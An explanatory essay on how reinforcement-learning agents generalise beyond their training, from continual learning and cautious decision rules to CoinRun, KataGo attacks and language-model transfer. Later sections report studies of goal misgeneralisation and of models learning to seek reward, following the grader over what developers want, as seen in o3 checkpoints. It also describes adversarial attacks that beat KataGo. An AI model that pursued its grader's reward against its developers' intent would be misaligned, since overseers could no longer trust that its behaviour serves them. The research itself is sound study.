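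A common test is Continual ImageNet, in which a network learns to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on in a long series. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily under ordinary training, but continual backpropagation preserved it. This method continually scores how much each unit in the network contributes and resets the least useful ones, so that some units are always free to learn. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) applies the method to robots that learn from a continuous stream of experience, along with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network at each step.

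The problem may also be smaller outside the laboratory. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments switched abruptly from one task to the next, and finds that networks lose less plasticity when the change is gradual. Developers could therefore make an abrupt change more gradual by blending the old task into the new one during training. An agent may not have time for this if lenders change their terms overnight.

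These remedies suggest that loss of plasticity is an engineering problem that can be solved. But classifying pictures is an easier test than controlling a robot, because a classifier's mistakes don't change which pictures come next. Agents that adapt only through their context avoid the problem because their weights never change, but they can learn only as much as the context can hold.

### Testing an agent that changes

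Safety testing normally assumes that the agent in use is the one that passed the test. An agent that keeps updating its weights breaks this assumption, and an update that helps under current conditions may remove a skill that the test confirmed. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that the usual practice of freezing an agent for evaluation does not suit the goal of continual adaptation. They add that the standard ways of choosing training settings may not work for agents meant to run for a long time.

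Test results can also become outdated for a frozen agent. Its weights haven't changed since it passed, but it may now face conditions that differ from those in the test, and the old results are then weak evidence of whether it is safe now. Supporters of continual learning can fairly argue that testing once is not enough for either frozen or learning agents.

Developers could test the learning process itself on many simulated histories, but the results would hold only for histories like those. They could also collect experience while the agent is in use, update a separate copy, and release that copy only after it passes the tests again, as firms do when they periodically retrain trading agents. An agent updated this way cannot respond to a change until the next release.

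In-context learning lets an agent adapt while its weights stay as tested, which seems to avoid this choice, but the agent's behaviour then depends on everything in the context. Even five minutes of price moves in the ten-asset market can produce far more histories than any test could try, so developers would still have to rely on the agent behaving similarly in similar histories.

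## The view that agents should act cautiously where training was thin

Better data, shared structure, simulators and continued learning all reduce the number of situations an agent is unprepared for, but none reduces it to zero. Supporters of caution conclude that developers should assume an agent will meet such situations and decide in advance how it will behave when it does not know what to do. Developers can do this without predicting each situation, just as a lift's brakes grip the rails when it falls too fast, whatever caused the fall.

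The agent must act more cautiously where it has little evidence. Ordinary training often fails to teach this because it rewards whatever works best in the situations the agent has already met.

### How limited training hides part of the problem

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or peek through the windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo. If the robot trains in only a few zoos, it can learn to read all their maps perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it should peek, even though peeking was the worse strategy in every training zoo. This can happen even when the new zoo is not unusual.

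The map contains all the information the robot needs, so in the usual sense nothing is hidden. What the robot lacks is the right way to read maps, because many ways fit the training zoos equally well and disagree about the new one. Uncertainty that comes from too little data, as opposed to chance in the world itself, is known as epistemic uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues treat the identity of the true environment as a hidden part of the state. A decision problem with a hidden part is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and they call this one the epistemic POMDP. It works as follows:

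1. A prior gives a probability to every environment the agent might face.
2. The training data change these probabilities, ruling out environments that contradict the evidence.
3. Each run takes place in one environment, picked at random with the updated probabilities. The agent sees the state but not which environment it is in.
4. The agent's score is its average return over such runs.

Let P(M | D) be the probability of environment M given the training data D, and J_M(π) the expected return of policy π in M. The score is then

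J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π),

where the sum runs over all possible environments. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the policy's expected return at test time, provided that the true environment came from the distribution the prior describes. The proof is short, because both quantities average the same returns with the same weights. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best possible policy for generalising. The condition matters, though. If the prior gives no probability to a market where lenders have changed their terms, that market does not affect the score at all.

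A policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of environments and loses 199 per step in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of environments but loses 1 per step on average across all environments.

The best policy may even use an action that is not the best in any environment. In another of their examples, two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first and loses 2 in the second, a second action does the reverse, and a third earns nothing in either. An agent without memory should always take the third action, because the others lose 0.5 on average. But an agent that remembers its rewards can try a risky action once, losing 0.5 on average, and then earn 1 at every later step. Whether an agent should hold back or experiment therefore depends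 on whether it can recover from a bad result and learn from it.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must say which of ten kinds it is. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. It learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the wrong answer. Two other agents performed equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first error, and the other eliminated wrong answers and moved on to the next most likely.

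If an agent's first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, it loses an average of 2 points per picture by repeating its wrong guesses. Guessing randomly after the first error reduces the loss to about 0.9 points, and ruling out answers that have failed reduces it to 0.5, even if the agent tries the remaining answers in random order. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Ghosh (2021) describes a similar failure in mazes, where an agent that walks into a wall once will keep walking into it.

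### Acting on disagreement between policies

Nobody can list all the environments that fit the training data of a video game. Ghosh and colleagues approximate them with an algorithm called LEEP:

1. The program draws several random samples, with repetition, from the training levels. Each sample stands for one environment that the evidence allows.
2. It trains a separate policy on each sample.
3. It combines the policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.
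4. During training, a penalty discourages each policy from differing from the combined one.

Suppose three policies go left 90% of the time and a fourth goes right 90% of the time. For each direction, the highest probability that any policy gives is 90%, so the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas a simple average would go left 70% of the time. If all four policies favour left, the combined policy does too. It therefore acts more randomly where the policies disagree, which prevents it from repeating one mistake forever.

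Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a set of games with generated levels. They chose games known for a large gap between training and test scores. LEEP trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. It beat PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 maze levels, PPO ended up worse than a random policy on new mazes, while LEEP did not.

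In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) compared LEEP and PPO with their own method, ExpGen, on all 16 games. ExpGen trains ten policies to earn rewards and another to visit as many different places as possible. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a few steps. The table gives average scores on new levels for six of the games.

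| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

A score of 8.3 in Maze means the agent solved 83% of new mazes. LEEP improved on PPO in Maze, Heist and BigFish but did worse in the other 13 games. Some of those worse results reflect poor learning more than poor generalisation, since LEEP scored only 5.3 in StarPilot even on its training levels, against 29.0 for PPO. LEEP divides its experience among four policies, and Zisselman and colleagues gave it 25 million steps, half as many as Ghosh and colleagues used.

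ExpGen works because exploring carries over to new mazes better than reward-seeking does. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring policy's score was 1.7% lower on new ones, compared with 38.8% for a policy trained on the reward. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploration needs limits where a wrong action could be disastrous. In those situations, developers could use the disagreement among policies that normally triggers exploration to make the agent stop instead.

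*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) encourages exploration by hiding information from the experts an agent imitates. In one task the experts inserted a peg without seeing the shape of the hole, and in another they could see only part of a maze. They explored more than fully informed experts, and policies that copied them did better on new tasks. The right amount to hide varies by task, and hiding too much leads to nearly random behaviour.

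### Subtracting a penalty where data are few

For agents that learn from a fixed record, caution usually takes the form of a pessimistic algorithm, which Rawat writes in general as

Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a),

where Q̂ is the ordinary estimate and Γ the penalty. In one standard version, Γ is proportional to 1/√N, with N the number of times the pair appears in the record, so four times as many examples halve the penalty. In the fund's ten recorded crisis days, the managers sold assets on eight and borrowed on two. Suppose the estimated value is 5 for selling and 6 for borrowing, and the penalty is 4/√N. The adjusted values are 3.6 and 3.2, so the cautious agent sells.

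Rawat tested this in a simulated shop that has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items at one of ten prices. The agents learned from 500 recorded runs. An algorithm with no penalty earned 24.7% of the best possible return because it chose prices whose value it had overestimated. Three pessimistic algorithms earned between 91.8% and 92.6%. Imitating the recorded prices earned 96.8% because the shop's pricing was already good. When Rawat raised the charge for unsold items from $2 to $10, every method earned about half of the best possible return.

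### Choosing for the worst case

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known (as with the throw of a die), from uncertainty, where there is no sound basis for assigning any (as with the effect of an unprecedented change in lending rules). The epistemic POMDP treats both as risk, because its prior must give every environment a probability.

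A robust decision rule needs only a set of possible models. It evaluates each policy in the model where that policy does worst, and picks the policy with the best result:

max over π of min over M of J_M(π).

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions under two possible models:

| | Model 1 (90% weight) | Model 2 (10% weight) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | −40 | 5 | −40 |
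| Action B | 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 2 |

A is better on average, and B is better in the worst case. A has the better average only if Model 1's weight is above 87.5%. If the 90% weight came from a long record of similar cases, A is a reasonable choice. If it is someone's rough guess, a small error would reverse the decision.

A compromise is to consider a range of weights. If the weight of Model 1 could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, A's lowest average is 0 and B's is 3.6, so the agent chooses B. If the range is 88% to 95%, A's lowest average is 4 and B's is about 3.8, so it chooses A. The robust rule doesn't require a single probability, but someone must still judge which models or weights to include.

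The comparison also changes if the agent chooses ten times, because it can try A once and switch to B if it loses 40. With this strategy, it earns 100 under Model 1 and loses 22 under Model 2, for an average of 87.8, while always choosing B earns 38 on average. This advantage disappears if a loss of 40 leaves the agent unable to continue.

In problems with many steps, a robust algorithm can apply the worst case to each transition. One common method considers every distribution close to the expected one. If p(s′) is the expected probability of the next state and V(s′) its value, the worst case has probabilities proportional to

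p(s′) · exp(−γV(s′)/θ),

which shifts probability towards bad outcomes, and a smaller θ means more caution. In Rawat's example of an engine that is equally likely to stay in good condition or wear out, the worst-case probability of wear is 52% with θ = 10 and 87% with θ = 0.5.

Rawat also measured how this kind of caution affects an agent that decides how much of its income to save. The cautious agent did only about 0.1% worse than an ordinary one when incomes followed the expected distribution. When the chance of the lowest income rose from 5% to 30%, with other low incomes also more common, it did better than the ordinary agent, but closed only about a fifth of the gap between the ordinary agent and one that knew the new distribution. The agent that was fully prepared for the new distribution did 11% worse than the ordinary one when incomes were as expected.

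Robust methods can also be too pessimistic. Their standard algorithms assume that the worst case can occur separately for every state and action, so the agent may prepare for several worst cases at once even if they could never happen together. Rawat notes that without this assumption, the problem becomes computationally intractable in general. Another way to improve robustness, listed by Jeen, is to train the agent against an adversary that picks difficult physical conditions.

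### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing over control

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The detector might measure how far an input lies from the nearest training examples, or how much several networks' outputs for it differ. If this measure passes a threshold, the agent slows down, switches to a simpler controller or asks a person for help.

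A low threshold causes many false alarms. Suppose a detector checks a trading agent's inputs every minute and wrongly triggers on 1% of familiar ones. It will raise about 980 false alarms in a year of 98,280 trading minutes. If a new condition arises once a year, only about one alarm in a thousand is real, and the people receiving them may stop taking them seriously. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more real changes.

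Handing over also requires somebody to be available. If each of 1,000 driverless cars needs a minute's help every ten hours, on average fewer than two need it at any moment, and a handful of operators can cope. This is true only if the requests are independent. One event can affect the whole fleet, as when a blackout in San Francisco led to a surge of confirmation requests from Waymo's cars.

The agent needs a safe action while it waits. A car on a quiet street can usually pull over, but a fund in a crisis has no similarly safe option. Keeping its investments exposes it to further losses, and selling them may lock in a bad price.

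Another option is to restrict where a system operates. Developers of driverless cars define an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A trading firm can similarly limit borrowing and the size of any one investment. These restrictions keep an agent closer to its training conditions and can limit the damage when it leaves them. However, an operational design domain depends on developers listing the right conditions, and conditions can change while a car is already on the road, for example if the traffic lights fail. A limit on borrowing works even if nobody notices that conditions have changed.

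### Whether an agent can tell what it does not know

Pessimism, detection and handover all depend on an estimate of the agent's uncertainty. Counting how often each state-action pair appears in the data works only when there are few possible pairs, so developers often measure disagreement between networks instead. But networks with the same design and training data can extrapolate in the same wrong way, and so agree on a wrong answer. A single network's confidence is also unreliable, since it can increase on inputs far from the training data. Developers also cannot check uncertainty estimates in situations where they have no outcome data, which are the situations where the agent most needs them.

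Disagreement among learned models can be useful near the recorded data, but its usefulness depends on how many models developers use to measure it. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), Ni, Derman and colleagues trained agents inside groups of learned world models, each a possible version of the real environment. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, the average score across 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots was 80.1 with 100 models, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five, a group size used in earlier work. The program ended a simulated trajectory once the models disagreed more than they ever did on the recorded data, so these results do not show whether disagreement is reliable farther from that data.

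A detector can also miss a change in the rules when the inputs look familiar. In the corridor task, for example, a reversed sign looks just like the signs from training. A detector that compares predicted with actual results could detect the change, but only after the agent has acted on the wrong assumption.

### What caution costs

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar cannot discover better options. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two options over 100 rounds. The recorded data cover only the first option, which gives a reward of 1 with 50% probability. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always picks it, for an expected total of 50. If the second option gives the same reward 90% of the time, an agent that tries it and stays with it can collect about 90. If it does so only 10% of the time, trying it ten times lowers the expected total by about 4. The second option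 is therefore worth the risk unless a single failure can do serious harm.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this reasoning to larger problems. It maximises the average return over the possible world models without penalising uncertainty, and the agent has a memory, so it can adapt during a run. Adding a mild penalty barely changed its average score on the 12 robot datasets, from 80.1 to 80.4, but the heaviest penalty reduced it to 57.4. The average fell further, to 22.5, when the program cut simulated trajectories short by stopping at any step more uncertain than 90% of the recorded steps. Short trajectories made the agent rely more on its estimates of later rewards, which were far too high without a penalty to lower them.

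Caution still helped in some tasks. Adding a penalty raised the score of a hopping robot trained on medium-quality data from 54.2 to 105.8. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY was among the best methods in 5 of 11 cases with poor-quality data and 5 of 7 with medium-quality data and moderate coverage, but in only 3 of 15 with medium-quality data and narrow coverage. The leading cautious method also averaged higher than NEUBAY on the 12 robot datasets, at 83.6. Caution therefore tends to help when the data records decent behaviour and little else, and to do more harm when the recorded behaviour is poor and the agent has to depart from it.

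Ni and colleagues tuned two training settings for each dataset by measuring results in the true environment, which is common practice in this research. A developer who has only a fixed dataset cannot do this, so they must decide how cautious to make the agent before learning whether the untried actions are better or disastrous. The benchmarks also understate the value of caution where mistakes are permanent, because a simulated robot that falls over can start again.

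## Do trained agents carry their skills into unseen situations?

How much caution an agent needs depends on how well its skills hold up in situations it has never met. If its training data limits what it can do, its skills should weaken outside the training distribution. But an agent that has practised in a tiny part of an environment should manage in most of the rest if the situations share enough structure. Researchers have tested this with games and, more recently, with language models.

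### New levels of the same game

When OpenAI built the game CoinRun in 2018, researchers usually trained and tested agents on the same levels, so an agent could score well by memorising them. CoinRun generates each level from a seed. A character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. The character dies if it touches an obstacle.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 game levels, and the ninth got a new level in every run, about two million in all. Every agent then played new levels from the same generator. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best.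 Since all nine trained for the same number of steps, the difference came from the variety of levels.

Deeper networks did better on new levels, whatever the size of the training set. Some techniques from image recognition, such as hiding random rectangles of the screen or penalising large weights, also narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and new ones. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these, perhaps because it kept the agent from relying on a memorised sequence of moves.

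OpenAI then built Procgen, which extends the idea to 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did far better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels also raised scores on the training levels. Memorisation cannot explain this, because more levels are harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set contains a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones, and that skills learned on some levels help on others.

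In another experiment, the agent trained without variety. It always started on the same first level and played the levels in a fixed order, advancing only when it completed one. In most games it became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels came in random order, its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Larger networks again carried more skill over to new levels. The largest had about 16 times as many weights as the smallest of the same design. An older, simpler design almost completely failed to train.

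These results favour the view that shared structure makes full coverage unnecessary. A 32-bit seed allows 4.3 billion levels, so ten thousand levels are only about one in 430,000. But agents learned the structure only after training on thousands of different levels, which was possible because a generator could produce them with very little computation. This also supports the case for simulators. The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so Procgen measures only transfer to new levels under unchanged rules.

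Researchers were still using Procgen to compare new methods in 2023, when Zisselman and colleagues tested ExpGen on it. CoinRun has also become a standard illustration of another problem, in which a model produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the famous examples.

### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

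An agent can keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with agents trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

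Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and define it by comparing two probabilities of the agent's trajectory τ in the test. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function. The second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over policies not optimised for anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent's return is low but p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ), so that the agent appears to be pursuing a goal other than the intended one. An agent that acts aimlessly in a new level also has a low return, but it fails the second condition.

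More levels of the same kind could not have prevented the failure. In every training level, touching the coin coincides with reaching the right-hand end, so every trajectory has the same return whether the reward is for the coin or for the end. The rewards therefore don't show which goal the developers intended, however many levels there are. Training adjusts the network only through these rewards, so it cannot favour one goal over the other. The result depends on which rule the network learns more easily, and running right was apparently easier than recognising a coin.

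*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50% by bumping into it. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

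A little variety of the right kind in training made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the test.

Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing it in the top right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agents still went to that corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. There is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

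A developer also has to know what to vary. In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent couldn't tell from its training whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys were plentiful in the test, the agents still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed the rewards.

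Of the five views, the coin experiment most supports the one that the limit comes from the data. The data lacked the fact that would have separated the goals, and the agents' good general skills did not make up for it. But a few well-chosen levels were enough to close the gap, so the experiment also supports filling gaps with a simulator, provided that someone thinks of the right variation. Measuring disagreement between networks would not have revealed the problem, because Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several training runs with different random starting points.

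### Opponents who look for the gaps

The CoinRun agents failed without anyone trying to make them fail, but in Go, researchers have trained programs to find situations that a strong player handles badly.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program and had learned mainly by playing against itself. The attacker plays Go badly by ordinary standards. It wins by leading KataGo into a position where a ring of KataGo's stones surrounds some of the attacker's, and KataGo fails to detect that the ring itself is in danger of capture. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

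Such a weakness should be easy to repair in Go, because the rules are exact, each player has few options per move, and amateurs quickly learn to defend against the ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already adopted one of them. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, began from positions typical of the attack. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues' own defence took nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The table shows how often attackers won. Search is the number of steps KataGo looks through before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

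| KataGo's defensive training | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Special positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions (December 2023) | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
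| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Defensive training cut the success rate of ring attacks from 97% to 65% at the same amount of search, and attackers found it harder to beat a KataGo that searched more. But attacking still took much less computing power than defending. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

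Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring that people would see as minor, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside. KataGo had learned to handle the many rings it trained on, but not the general idea, which any amateur can state in a sentence. The remaining defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design that processes images differently. It also lost to ring attacks, so the original design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same habits has little reason to explore odd positions, and can settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works in all its own games.

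This is evidence against the view that shared structure is enough for skills to carry over. The structure exists and is simple, but the network did not learn it. Go's simulator is exact, so simulator error cannot explain the failure. Self-play gave the network no incentive to visit these positions. A rare position hardly affects an agent's average result when chance decides what it meets, but an opponent can bring about the same position in game after game. In the terms of the offline theory, the attacker raises the ratio of how often a situation comes up in use to how often it came up in training.

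The nine rounds are also relevant to the view that agents must keep learning. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the last attacker, usually in more than 95% of games, but remained vulnerable to the next one. Continued learning repaired known faults quickly, but KataGo had to lose some games to each fault first.

### Training a language model in one domain and testing it in another

Language models start with far more knowledge than a game-playing agent, having learned from a large share of the world's text. One might expect them to carry new skills further. At Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested this with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, and four text-based environments:

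- ALFWorld, in which the agent does household tasks such as slicing an apple
- WebShop, in which it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with longer and harder tasks than ALFWorld's

The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time, for 150 steps, and tested it in the other three. They repeated every experiment three times. The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so reinforcement learning would have had few successes to reward. They therefore first trained it to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own earlier attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in per cent from that starting point.

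| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| In ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| In WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| In Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| In SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

After training in any one of the four environments, the model did much better there and worse in each of the other three. Training on ALFWorld's household tasks nearly quadrupled its success in ALFWorld but almost halved it in SciWorld, whose tasks are the most similar. The model's total success across the three environments it hadn't trained in fell by about 9% after training in SciWorld, 14% after Sokoban, 26% after WebShop and 29% after ALFWorld.

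Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the environments that would explain this order. Realism did not explain it, since training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, preserved more skill in SciWorld than training on household tasks did. They propose two other properties. State information richness is how much the agent has to read to find what matters, which they measured by the average length of a state's description. Planning complexity is how hard it is to put together a long plan, which they measured by the average number of steps the starting model took, counting every failure as the maximum of 50. Sokoban and SciWorld score fairly high on both. WebShop has long descriptions (3,063 characters on average) but its tasks take only 33.9 steps, while ALFWorld's tasks take 42.0 steps but its descriptions average only 1,572 characters.

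Four environments is a small sample for such a conclusion, and Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative. The planning figures for ALFWorld (42.0 steps) and SciWorld (43.5) are particularly close. Liu and colleagues ruled out one rival explanation, that a model that learns more also forgets more. When they doubled the training in Sokoban, the model improved there by more than it had in ALFWorld, and still did better overall in the other environments.

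The case for information richness is stronger because the researchers also varied it. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as a description of a monitor showing a page from an online shop, but kept the tasks the same. Success in the other environments was 33.4% higher after WebShop training, 7.0% higher after ALFWorld training and 5.7% higher after Sokoban training than after the same training without the extra text. A model that has to pick out what matters seems to learn a habit that helps elsewhere. Even so, the combined success rate in the other environments stayed slightly below its starting level after WebShop training and well below it after ALFWorld training, so the extra text mostly reduced the losses from training.

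Letting the model reason step by step before acting also preserved more of its skill in other environments, though it did not always help in the one where the model trained. The initial imitation stage protected skill in the environments it covered, including WebShop. Training on Sokoban cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% in a model without that stage, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in a model with it. The imitation data did not include Sokoban. After training on WebShop, Sokoban success fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in a model with the imitation stage, but stayed about the same in a model without it.

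For a small model trained in one narrow domain, the training data did limit how well its skills carried over, and the skill it kept in other domains came largely from earlier training. Developers who keep training an agent after release face the same loss if its new experience is narrow. The study does not show what happens when a much larger model trains in hundreds of environments at once. It suggests that developers should focus less on making simulators resemble the real world and more on making them demanding for the agent.

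### What varied training teaches an agent to pursue

The obvious lesson from these experiments is to make training more varied. Variety also affects which goals an agent acquires, but its effect is not always the same as that of misplacing a few coins.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A trait can be anything a model does in some runs but not others, such as hedging its answers or thinking about how it will be graded. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

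A trait can spread during training without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets up a minimal case with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer has a hidden quality, which alone determines its chance of a reward. Better answers tend to have more of a trait that does not affect the reward. Training that makes good answers more likely will therefore tend to make the trait more common, just as running right came along with collecting coins. The policy is a table with a separate entry for each answer, so the trait can spread without any extrapolation by a network.

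Training in more environments gives strategies that work everywhere a greater advantage over tricks that work in only one. Suppose an agent trains for a million runs. If the runs are split evenly among ten environments, it has 100,000 in which to learn the tricks of each, but if they are split among 10,000, it has only 100. A strategy that works everywhere can improve with all million runs in both cases. Working out what the grader rewards and then supplying it is such a strategy, because every training environment has a grader.

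*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, turns this into a toy model. It divides runs into those in which the agent reasons about how to get the reward and those in which it simply does the task. Both approaches improve with practice and can become equally good. The agent increasingly uses whichever approach succeeds more often, and part of what it learns in one environment carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward has an advantage on average at the start and carries over at least as well as task-specific skill, it takes over once the number of environments passes a threshold. The rarer such reasoning is at first, the higher the threshold, and each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor.

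This conclusion follows largely from the essay's assumptions, several of which the essay describes as unrealistic. One is that a model that reasons about reward gains nothing from getting better at a task directly. One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on the same task skills, in which case it would be extra work with no benefit and training should not select for it. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and is not reward-seeking. Varied training should strengthen useful general skills by the same mechanism, as supporters of shared structure hope.

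Still, varied training can correct only some unintended goals. Placing coins at random teaches an agent not to run right, because running right then earns less reward. No training environment can teach an agent in this way not to seek reward, because a capable agent that correctly works out what earns reward will score at least as well as one with the intended goal. The two agents behave differently only where the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, or where nobody is grading.

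Højmark and colleagues built a test for this difference. They taught a model that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one long reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader more. Earlier work on the same run had found that the model reasoned about its grader more as training went on. The result supports the idea that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking, but it does not test whether varied training adds to it, because the four versions differed in the length of their training, not its variety.

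## Can language models learn by reinforcement what they almost never try?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, which produces the base model. They later use reinforcement learning to make the model better at particular tasks. The model learns from its own attempts, so training can reward only what those attempts contain. If the base model almost never attempts the right solution, its pretraining data may limit what reinforcement can teach it.

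### Learning from answers a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer by comparing it with a known result or running the code against tests. The most common training method for such tasks is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to one problem, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
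2. A checker gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the advantage of answer i as

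Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* adds that every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

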